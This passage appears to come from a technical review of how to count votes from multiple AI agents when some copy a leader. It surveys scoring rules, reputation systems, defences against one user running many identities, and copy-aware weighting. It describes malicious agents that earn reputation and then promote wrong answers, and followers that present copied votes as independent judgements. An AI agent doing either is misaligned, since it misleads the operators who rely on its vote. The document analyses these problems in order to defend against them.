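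The advantage of honesty can be very small. In one of their examples, either 25% or 75% of voters privately favour yes, with equal probability. A voter that favours yes should forecast a yes share of 62.5%, and one that favours no should forecast 37.5%. A voter expects a total score of 1.766 if it is honest and 1.734 if it gives the best dishonest report. With possible shares of 45% and 55%, the advantage shrinks to 0.00005, so agents have almost no incentive to be honest about a closely divided question.

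Agents can also earn the maximum score of 2 by all copying a leader and forecasting a unanimous vote. An agent that instead reports its own doubts scores less. The protocol keeps votes sealed until the question closes, which gives some protection as long as agents can't learn or predict the leader's vote.

### Credibility Governance

He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Governance*, base reputation on changes in opinion. They designed the system for groups that must choose between competing ideas before reliable evidence is available. Each idea has a public signal, which rises when credible agents move towards it, and agents gain credibility when the signal of the idea they support rises. With the settings used in the experiments, the two updates in each round are:

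new signal = 0.6 × old signal + 0.4 × (change in support × supporters' average credibility − surge penalty)

new credibility = old credibility + 0.1 × change in signal × e^(−0.5 × support)

Support is an idea's share of the weighted vote. An agent's weight is its confidence multiplied by e^(2 × credibility), so small differences in credibility can add up to large differences in influence.

The last term in the credibility formula, the bonus for early support, is 0.95 when an idea has 10% support and 0.64 when it has 90%. The same rise in the signal therefore earns about 50% more credibility at 10% support than at 90%. The bonus depends on the idea's popularity in that round, so a new supporter receives the same bonus as a longer-standing one.

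The surge penalty lowers an idea's signal when support grows quickly without credible backing. It increases with the speed of the surge and with the gap between 1 and the supporters' average credibility. But every agent starts with a credibility of 1, so the penalty is zero at first and can't restrain an opening surge.

He and colleagues tested Credibility Governance with 100 language-model agents that chose between two fields of physics, one of which the simulation treated as correct. Seventy agents started with the wrong choice and 30 with the right one. Ten of those 30 had instructions that made them very hard to persuade. In ten runs of 30 rounds each, Credibility Governance moved most of the group to the right choice. Under equal voting and voting weighted by stakes, the group drifted further from it, while agents that saw no social information improved slowly. The group also recovered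 best from a burst of misinformation under Credibility Governance.

Results worsened when He and colleagues removed the credibility updates, the early bonus or the surge penalty. But the setup favoured the right answer, because the wrong side had no equally stubborn group. A system that rewards firm early supporters might do much worse if those supporters were mistaken.

Rewarding changes in opinion can also reward an agent for starting a herd. Suppose a leader changes its vote, its followers copy it, and support for its idea jumps from 10% to 60% in one round. If every agent's credibility is 1 and the old signal was zero, the signal rises by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Whether the idea is right or wrong, every supporter then gains 0.1 × 0.2 × e^(−0.3), or about 0.015, which raises its voting weight by 3%.

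If support then stays at 60%, the signal fades towards zero and the remaining supporters gradually lose what they gained, but an agent that leaves right after the surge keeps its gain. The system's listed settings include a penalty for switching, but the published credibility formula doesn't contain it, so it is unclear how much the penalty would deter such an agent.

He and colleagues acknowledge that the signal can fail when coordination drives opinion. Their system withstood several kinds of attack better than the alternatives, but they did not test it against groups that collude or agents that build credibility to exploit it later. They got worse results when they based credibility on each field's measured progress, because progress was noisy and slow to appear. A panel that eventually learns the right answers can do better by awarding credibility when those answers arrive.

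### One user with many identities

In a mirroring attack, one user joins an oracle under several identities and submits the same data through each. Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu show in *An Incentive-Compatible Reward Sharing Mechanism for Mitigating Mirroring Attacks* why common payment rules encourage this. Each identity has one vote, and the identities that match the majority share the reward in proportion to their stakes. A user with eight tokens can divide them among eight identities without reducing its share of the reward, and the seven extra votes make its answer more likely to win.

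Their alternative divides the reward among the winning identities in proportion to each one's stake raised to a power d, where d is greater than 1. If d is 2, eight tokens on one identity count as 64, while eight identities with one token each count as 8 in total. A user who splits tokens this way may still win more often because they have eight votes, so d must be large enough to outweigh that advantage. Aeeneh and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the smallest such d.

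With that value, the situation in which every user runs one identity is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no user can gain by being the only one to change. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Users' readings are independent and equally accurate, and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.
- Users want only the reward and never falsify what they observed.
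- No user has enough stake to decide the result alone.

In an example with ten users who each held two to eight tokens, the user being studied held eight and did best by running eight identities when d was 1. The oracle's error rate rose as that user added identities.

The remedy makes rewards less equal. If d is 2 and all ten users give the winning answer, a user with eight of the 55 tokens gets 18.8% of the reward instead of 14.5%, and a user with two tokens gets 1.2% instead of 3.6%. Wealthy users can then widen the gap by staking their winnings.

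The rule is also weaker against an attacker that cares about the result itself. Cai and colleagues use a similar rule and also make voting weight grow more slowly than stake. They considered an attacker that valued the result at 50 when all the voters together could earn 10. If 90% of honest voters opposed the attacker, splitting its stake was profitable only when it held more than about 41% of all tokens. If only 55% opposed it, most of the settings they tried failed to deter the attack. Raising the voters' reward to match the attacker's potential gain fixed this in most cases.

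Neither rule does much to stop a follower from copying a peer. In a mirroring attack, one owner makes a single observation and counts it many times, so there is an incentive to combine the owner's stakes. In mirror voting, each follower has a separate owner and usually a single identity, which is already what the rule by Aeeneh and colleagues encourages. That rule pays agents that match the majority, so a follower still gains by copying an accurate leader. Their equilibrium excludes such copying only because they assume that users' readings are independent.

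### Dissent rewards, decay and caps

Many of these rules give a follower no reason to stop copying if everyone else continues. Johnson's protocol might fix this by rewarding minority voters when later evidence shows they were right. For example, a correct vote could earn 1 point, plus a bonus if the majority was wrong.

If everyone else copies the leader, a follower that also copies earns 0.8 points on average. A follower that uses its own judgement earns 0.7 points, plus the bonus on the 14% of questions where it is right and the leader is wrong. Any bonus above 0.71 points therefore makes independent judgement the better choice.

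The bonus is much less effective at keeping the first follower from copying. When the others vote independently, the majority is seldom wrong, so an independent follower earns the bonus on only 3.4% of questions and a copier on 2.3%. The bonus would have to exceed 9.3 points to make copying unprofitable. But with a bonus above 8.3 points, a follower surrounded by copiers would do best to vote against the leader every time, regardless of its own evidence. A bonus of one or two points avoids this problem, and the operator can rely on hidden votes to discourage the first copier.

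Rewarding dissent works only if someone eventually discovers the group's mistakes. A system that treats the majority's answer as the truth will never reward a dissenter for being right. Johnson therefore lets trusted agents dispute entries that the group has already accepted. A successful dispute raises the agent's reputation and a rejected one lowers it. If the gain and the loss are equal, an agent should dispute an entry when it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold falls to 25%. New reviewers judge the dispute, which helps only if they don't follow the same leader.

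Reputation decay gradually discounts old results. Johnson's simulation uses a rate of 1% per round, which halves the weight of past evidence in about 69 rounds. Decay makes a score respond more quickly to new results, so an overrated leader loses its reputation sooner once its mistakes are discovered. It doesn't lower an inactive agent's score, because good and bad outcomes fade equally. The drawback is that an agent's record never carries more weight than about 100 votes, assuming the agent votes every round and the decay accumulates. The margin of error for an 80% accurate agent is then about eight points, which is too wide to identify the rare leader that is accurate enough to be worth copying.

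Johnson also caps the reputation that agents can gain from certain bonuses. Without a cap, two agents could keep staging disputes meant to fail, and one of them would collect the reward each time its entry survived.

Another cap limits the weight of any single agent's vote. This helps when reputation determines voting weight, but it does little about copying. In the nine-agent panel, the leader has only one vote, yet the group still loses 9.6 points of accuracy when followers copy the leader half the time, because most of the leader's influence comes through the followers' votes.

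## Counting votes that depend on one another

Hidden votes and better rewards reduce copying but rarely end it, so some of the votes an operator collects may still be copies. The operator can partly correct for this by counting the votes differently. The size of the correction depends on what the operator knows about the agents, and even the best counting method recovers only part of the accuracy lost to copying.

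### Weights for independent votes

Suppose a question has two options that are equally likely at the start, and the agents' errors are independent. A vote from an agent that is right with probability p then multiplies the odds on its answer by p/(1 − p), which is 4 for an agent that is right 80% of the time and 7/3 for one that is right 70%. Multiplying these factors is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so the best rule gives each agent a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)) and picks the answer with the larger total. In the nine-agent panel, the leader gets a weight of 1.39 and each follower gets 0.85, so the leader's vote counts as much as about 1.6 followers' votes.

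If the nine agents vote independently, these log-odds weights don't change any decision. The leader and four followers still outvote the other four, and the leader and three followers still lose to the other five, as they would under simple majority. The weights change a decision only when the leader's vote is worth more than two followers' votes, which requires the leader's accuracy to be above 84.5%.

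Copying can make weighted voting worse than a simple majority vote. Suppose the leader and three followers that always copy it vote A, while five independent followers vote B. The copiers share the leader's record, so the system rates all four at 80%. Their votes multiply the odds on A by 4⁴, or 256, and the other five multiply the odds on B by (7/3)⁵, or about 69. Weighted voting therefore picks A at about 3.7 to 1. But the three copies contain no new information. Counting the leader's judgement only once gives 4 against 69, which favours B by about 17 to 1, and a simple majority would also have picked B.

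The weights also depend on how the system calculates the ratings. If it rates agents by their agreement with the majority, which copying inflates, the leader's vote counts as much as about 2.5 followers' votes at c = 0.5, and the group's accuracy falls to 80.5%, from 81.9% under simple majority.

### Discounting votes that may be copies

An operator that knows the leader and the copying rate, c, can calculate how much evidence each follower's vote adds. A follower agrees with the leader with probability 0.7 + 0.3c if the leader is right and 0.3 + 0.7c if the leader is wrong. At c = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.85 and 0.65, so a follower's agreement multiplies the odds on the leader's answer by 0.85/0.65, or 1.31. An independent vote would multiply them by 2.33.

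A follower that disagrees with the leader cannot have copied it, so its vote keeps its full value of 2.33. An operator should therefore discount a known copier's vote only when it matches the leader's.

In the example, suppose the operator doesn't know that the three followers always copy and assumes that all eight copy half the time. The odds on A are then 4 × 1.31³, or about 8.9, against 69 for B. This favours B by 7.7 to 1, so a rough estimate of the copying rate is enough to correct the decision.

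The improvement is smaller across many questions. The next table compares simple majority with the best possible count in the nine-agent panel, where accuracy without copying is 91.5%.

| Copying rate c | Simple majority | Best count if the operator knows c | Best count if it knows which votes are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.9% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| 0.75 | 80.1% | 81.6% | 82.6% |

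At c = 0.5, the group loses 9.6 points to copying. Knowing the copying rate recovers 2.3 of them, and identifying every copied vote recovers 4.3. No method of counting the votes can recover the rest, because followers never gave their own judgement on the questions where they copied.

To calculate the discount, the operator needs the followers' accuracy when they judge alone, which is 70% here, rather than the higher figure in their records. Measuring it usually requires collecting some votes in private. The operator also needs a probability of copying, either from a leader-swap test or from a method like the one Dong and colleagues used for bookstores.

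### Weighting by correlated errors

An operator that doesn't know who copies whom can work from correlations instead. It needs questions with known answers, from which it calculates each agent's accuracy and the covariance of every pair's correctness. It then chooses the weights so that, for each agent i,

sum over all agents j of (covariance of i and j × weight of j) = accuracy of i − 0.5

Of all weighted counts, this one has the largest average margin in favour of the right answer relative to how much the margin varies. An agent whose errors overlap with those of many others gets less weight than it would based on its accuracy alone.

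For the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5, the equations give each follower a weight of 0.68 and the leader a weight of −0.84. The leader's weight is negative, even though it is the most accurate agent, because the followers' votes already contain a lot of its judgement. If the followers split four to four, the four who disagree with the leader certainly voted independently, while the four who agree may have copied it, so the evidence favours the dissenters. With these weights, the leader's answer wins only if at least five followers support it. This is also the best rule for an operator that knows the copying rate, so accuracy is again 84.2%.

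This method needs a lot of data. Nine agents have 36 pairwise correlations, and with 200 questions, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.07, a third of the true correlation of 0.21 between two followers. Errors of that size can produce erratic weights, particularly when several agents are nearly identical. It is safer to estimate one average correlation for each group of similar agents, and to test the weights on questions not used to calculate them. The weights also go out of date when the agents start following someone else.

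Researchers have begun to apply this idea to language models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) replaces majority voting with rules that use correlations among the models' responses, according to Sakai, Song and Larson in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026).

### Capping the weight of a group

Capping the total weight of a clone group is cruder than estimating correlations, but it doesn't require known answers. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) caps a group of m agents at the weight of its strongest member multiplied by 1 + 0.15(√m − 1). Three equally weighted clones count as at most 1.11 votes, and nine as at most 1.3.

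Suppose the leader and its three copiers in the example all run on one model, and the five other agents run on five different models. With the cap applied to the log-odds weights, B wins at about 14 to 1. If the copiers run on different models from the leader, the cap has no effect and A still wins. If the leader and copiers share one model and the five B voters share another, the cap reduces the weight of both groups, and A wins at 1.8 to 1. The cap corrects for a shared model, so it helps against copying only when the copiers run on the same model as the leader.

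The cap is also strict. By the formula for the effective number of votes, three votes are equal to 1.11 independent votes only if their errors have a correlation of about 0.85. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, three copies that worked alone were equal to 1.7 to 2.1 independent votes. Those experiments used questions on which the copies had first disagreed, which makes the copies look more independent than they usually are. Even so, the cap probably discards useful judgements when clones answer separately.

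The cap is part of MiniRep, which Zhang and colleagues designed for groups where some agents may earn a good reputation honestly and later use it to promote wrong answers. MiniRep checks every answer before counting it, using a small language model trained to judge correctness. If an agent's current answer looks poor, its vote counts for less, however good its record. This is a sensible protection against an overrated leader, because reputation becomes only one of several reasons to trust a vote.

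The tests used ten agents, three of them malicious in the attacked runs, and 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. On competition mathematics, MiniRep was right 66.75% of the time when every agent was honest, compared with 59.25% for simple majority, the best of seven alternatives. With malicious agents, MiniRep scored 61.95% and the best alternative, a Beta reputation, scored 54.37%. The advantage disappeared when all the agents ran on weaker models: the two scored 35.7% and 36.0%.

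Other results were mixed. On programming tasks with honest agents, MiniRep scored 1.75 points lower than simple majority. With malicious agents, it beat the best alternative by only 0.23 points. On labelling emotions in text, it did better on one measure of accuracy and worse on another.

These results don't show how much the cap helps, because the researchers compared complete systems and never removed the cap alone. The check on current answers may explain most of the gain. The agents also answered without debate, so they couldn't copy one another.

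MiniRep needs data on which agents share a model. Zhang and colleagues expect a registry of agents to supply that data, which is reasonable inside one company. In an open network, the registry may contain only what owners choose to declare. Models with different names can also be similar, as Kim and colleagues found.

The corrections need different information and can lead to different decisions in the example:

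| Correction | What the operator must know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds weights alone | Each agent's accuracy | A, 3.7 to 1 |
| Discount for copying half the time | The leader, the copying rate and the followers' accuracy when alone | B, 7.7 to 1 |
| Correlation weights from the panel at c = 0.5 | Each agent's accuracy and every pair's correlation | B |
| Cap on clone groups | Which agents share a model | B, 14 to 1, if only the leader and its copiers do |
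| Counting the copied judgement once | Which votes are copies on this question | B, 17 to 1 |

### Learning the pattern from a few private votes

Private votes can show how much agents influence one another, and the operator may not need many. Adachi, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus*, study groups that choose what they like best, such as a conference venue. Interviewing members privately avoids the influence present in a public show of hands but takes much more effort.

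In their model, an agent's public preference is a weighted average of everyone's true preferences. One example has an influencer and a follower. The influencer gives 90% of the weight to its own preference and 10% to the follower's, while the follower gives 60% to the influencer's and only 40% to its own. Suppose they value two options as follows:

| | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer's true value | 10 | 4 |
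| Follower's true value | 0 | 8 |
| True total | 10 | 12 |
| Influencer's public value | 9 | 4.4 |
| Follower's public value | 6 | 5.6 |
| Public total | 15 | 10 |

Y is better for the pair, but both agents prefer X in public. A vote would be unanimous for X, even though the follower values it at zero.

Adachi and colleagues prove that no rule for combining public preferences picks the true winner under every possible pattern of influence, unless all the agents agree on the best option. But an operator that knows the pattern can often reverse the influence. In the example, the follower's true value is three times its public value minus twice the influencer's, so its true value for Y is 3 × 5.6 − 2 × 4.4 = 8.

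Reversing the pattern also magnifies errors. If the operator's estimate of the follower's public value is off by 1, its estimate of the true value is off by 3. If the follower used the same weights as the influencer, their public values would always be identical, and no calculation could separate them. Full copying causes the same problem in the nine-agent panel.

Their method learns the pattern by comparing public and private votes on the same pairs of options. It requests a private vote only while its estimates are too uncertain. They prove that, under their assumptions, the share of rounds that need a private vote shrinks towards zero while the group's choice approaches the true best option. The method outperformed simpler versions of itself on realistic tasks such as planning a trip and setting a room's temperature. The proof requires a fixed pattern that can be learned from the votes,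 so it would not cover followers that copy more on hard questions.

The model concerns preferences, for which the uninfluenced answer is right by definition. On a factual question, an agent's uninfluenced judgement can be wrong, and influence from a better-informed agent can improve it. An operator with factual questions could still use the design: ask followers for private votes on a random sample of the questions, estimate the copying rate from them, and discount their other votes accordingly. This makes sense when a private answer takes a lot of work, such as hours of research. If it takes only one more call to a model, the operator may as well make every vote private.

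### Delegating openly

A follower that trusts the leader's judgement more than its own has a good reason to defer, but it does harm when it presents the copied vote as a separate judgement. Under open delegation, the follower declares that it has passed its vote to the leader. Voting systems that allow this are called "liquid democracy".

If the system then gives the leader all the delegated votes, the result is the same as with copying. But because the operator knows which votes are the agents' own, it can count the leader once instead. In the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5, this raises accuracy from 81.9% to 86.2%, the same as if the operator could identify every copy. Agents will declare their delegations only if they lose nothing by doing so, so the system should reward delegating at least as much as casting a copied vote.

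Sakai and colleagues tested delegation in which the agents make no such choice. They asked a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 12,032 multiple-choice questions, 128 times each, and divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group acted as a voter, and software calculated how it delegated its weight. A group whose eight answers agreed kept its weight on that answer. A group with scattered answers passed most of its weight to groups whose written reasoning resembled its own, and those groups passed some of it on, until all the weight was assigned to answers.

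This rule was right on 42.2% of questions, a small gain over the 40.7% for majority voting among the groups. On the harder questions, where no answer had at least 12 of the 16 votes, it corrected 366 majority errors but made 185 correct decisions wrong.

They also worked out when delegation overturns a majority. Suppose k voters support the majority answer and m support the minority answer, with n voters in total. For each side, let r be the weight it delegates divided by the weight it keeps, and let s be the share of its delegated weight that goes to the other side. If the voters on each side behave alike, the minority wins when

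n × (r × s for the majority − r × s for the minority) > k − m

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The majority delegated 2.49 times as much weight as it kept, and 53% of the delegated weight went to the minority. The minority delegated 2.06 times as much as it kept, and 48% of that went to the majority. The left side of the formula comes to 5.4, which exceeds the four-vote lead, so the right answer won. The formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the harder questions where one of the two leading answers won.

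The formula does not depend on which answer is right. On an engineering question, the model was more consistent when it was wrong, and the rule chose the wrong answer. Sakai and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Kahng and colleagues that no delegation rule that relies only on local information can improve on direct voting without sometimes doing harm.

Hidden copying could make this rule less reliable, because the rule favours voters whose reasoning is similar, and followers that copied the leader's explanation along with its vote would look very similar. The experiment used separate answers, so it didn't test this. An operator using such a rule should apply it to reasoning that the agents wrote before they saw one another's.

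### Overturning a majority

Other systems keep the majority's answer by default but look for signs that it is wrong. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions. They split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered accuracy by 19.16 points, so the difficulty is in telling when the dissenter is right.

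Minority Sentinel uses a set of decision trees trained on 22 features of each debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's arguments, whether the dissenter raised new points, and how many agents switched sides without giving a substantive reason. This last feature was among the five the trees used most, and it is close to a direct measure of copying. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the arguments.

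The system overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. He and colleagues also let GPT-4o read the debates and decide for itself. It adopted a correct dissenter's answer more often, 70 times in all, but it also turned 94 correct decisions into wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 1.37 points. A rule that rarely overturns the majority can therefore be more useful than one that finds more of the majority's mistakes.

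The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks using the same predictions they used to score the system. One of those benchmarks had only 33 split votes. The best single cut-off for all six gave a gain of 1.08 points, but they chose it using the same predictions too. In six of the nine wrong reversals, the majority had argued its case reasonably well, but the dissenter had behaved like a correct one by holding firm, sounding confident or seeming to offer new arguments. The other three involved questions with more than one reasonable interpretation.

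AgentAuditor, a system proposed by Yang and colleagues, examines the agents' reasoning instead of counting their votes. It breaks each agent's explanation into steps and merges steps with the same meaning, producing a tree that branches where the agents disagree. At each branch, a language model compares the next few steps on either side and chooses the better-supported side. If the choice is uncertain, the model follows several branches to the end before deciding.

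This approach suits mirror voting because merging turns a copied explanation into a single branch, however many agents repeat it. The judging model still receives a list of the agents behind each branch as a hint. Yang and colleagues trained it on cases where the majority was wrong so that it would not simply follow the larger group. An operator could also leave out the list.

AgentAuditor was on average 2.7 to 3.6 points more accurate than majority voting across five ways of organising the agents. On a set of school mathematics problems, it found the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but some agent was right, and it rejected 2.7% of correct majorities. On harder competition problems, these figures were 82% and 8.3%.

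Those rates show when the audit is worth using. It helps if there is at least one correct minority to rescue for every 24 correct majorities on the school problems, or about one for every ten on the competition problems. A panel that is usually right has few mistakes to correct, and the gains did shrink with better models, from more than three points with the weakest on the school problems to between 0.4 and 0.7 points with the strongest.

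Neither system can help when every agent gives the same answer for the same reasons, because there is no dissenter to support and no branch to examine. Heavy copying makes such votes more common.

### When to collect new answers

Collecting new answers often improves accuracy more than refining the count. In the nine-agent panel at c = 0.5, the best count that uses only the copying rate is right 84.2% of the time. Suppose the operator instead keeps the leader's vote, discards the other eight, and asks three followers again without showing them any votes. If the operator accepts the leader's answer unless all three reject it, the group is right 84.7% of the time. Using four new answers with log-odds weights raises accuracy to 86.3%, and using eight restores the full 91.5%.

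Raising accuracy from 84.2% to 91.5% prevents about seven wrong decisions in every 100. The eight new answers are worth buying if together they cost less than 7% of what a wrong decision costs.

An operator should discard the followers' votes and ask again in any of these situations:

1. The result depends on an uncertain copying rate. The operator can calculate the odds at the lowest and highest plausible rates, and ask again if the winner changes or the odds fall below the level it requires. If it requires 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, even a unanimous vote in the nine-agent panel is not enough once c exceeds about 61%.
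2. The copying rate is above the tipping point, which is 29% for this panel, and there are no private votes to fall back on.
3. Reasonable corrections disagree. If a discount for copying favours one answer and a cap on clone groups favours the other, the votes do not contain enough information to settle the question.
4. The agents' logs show that only one of them examined the evidence. The operator then has one judgement, whatever the tally says.

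The operator should set these conditions before it sees the result. If it asks again only when it dislikes the answer, it will tend to keep mistakes it likes.

The new answers must come from fresh sessions that don't include the earlier votes, the leader's explanation or the announced result. If the agents all run on one model, some of the new answers should come from another, because the same model may just repeat its errors. If someone can check the fact directly, that is better than another vote. In the code-library case, a second agent could open the maintainers' website and see whether the first one read the notice correctly.
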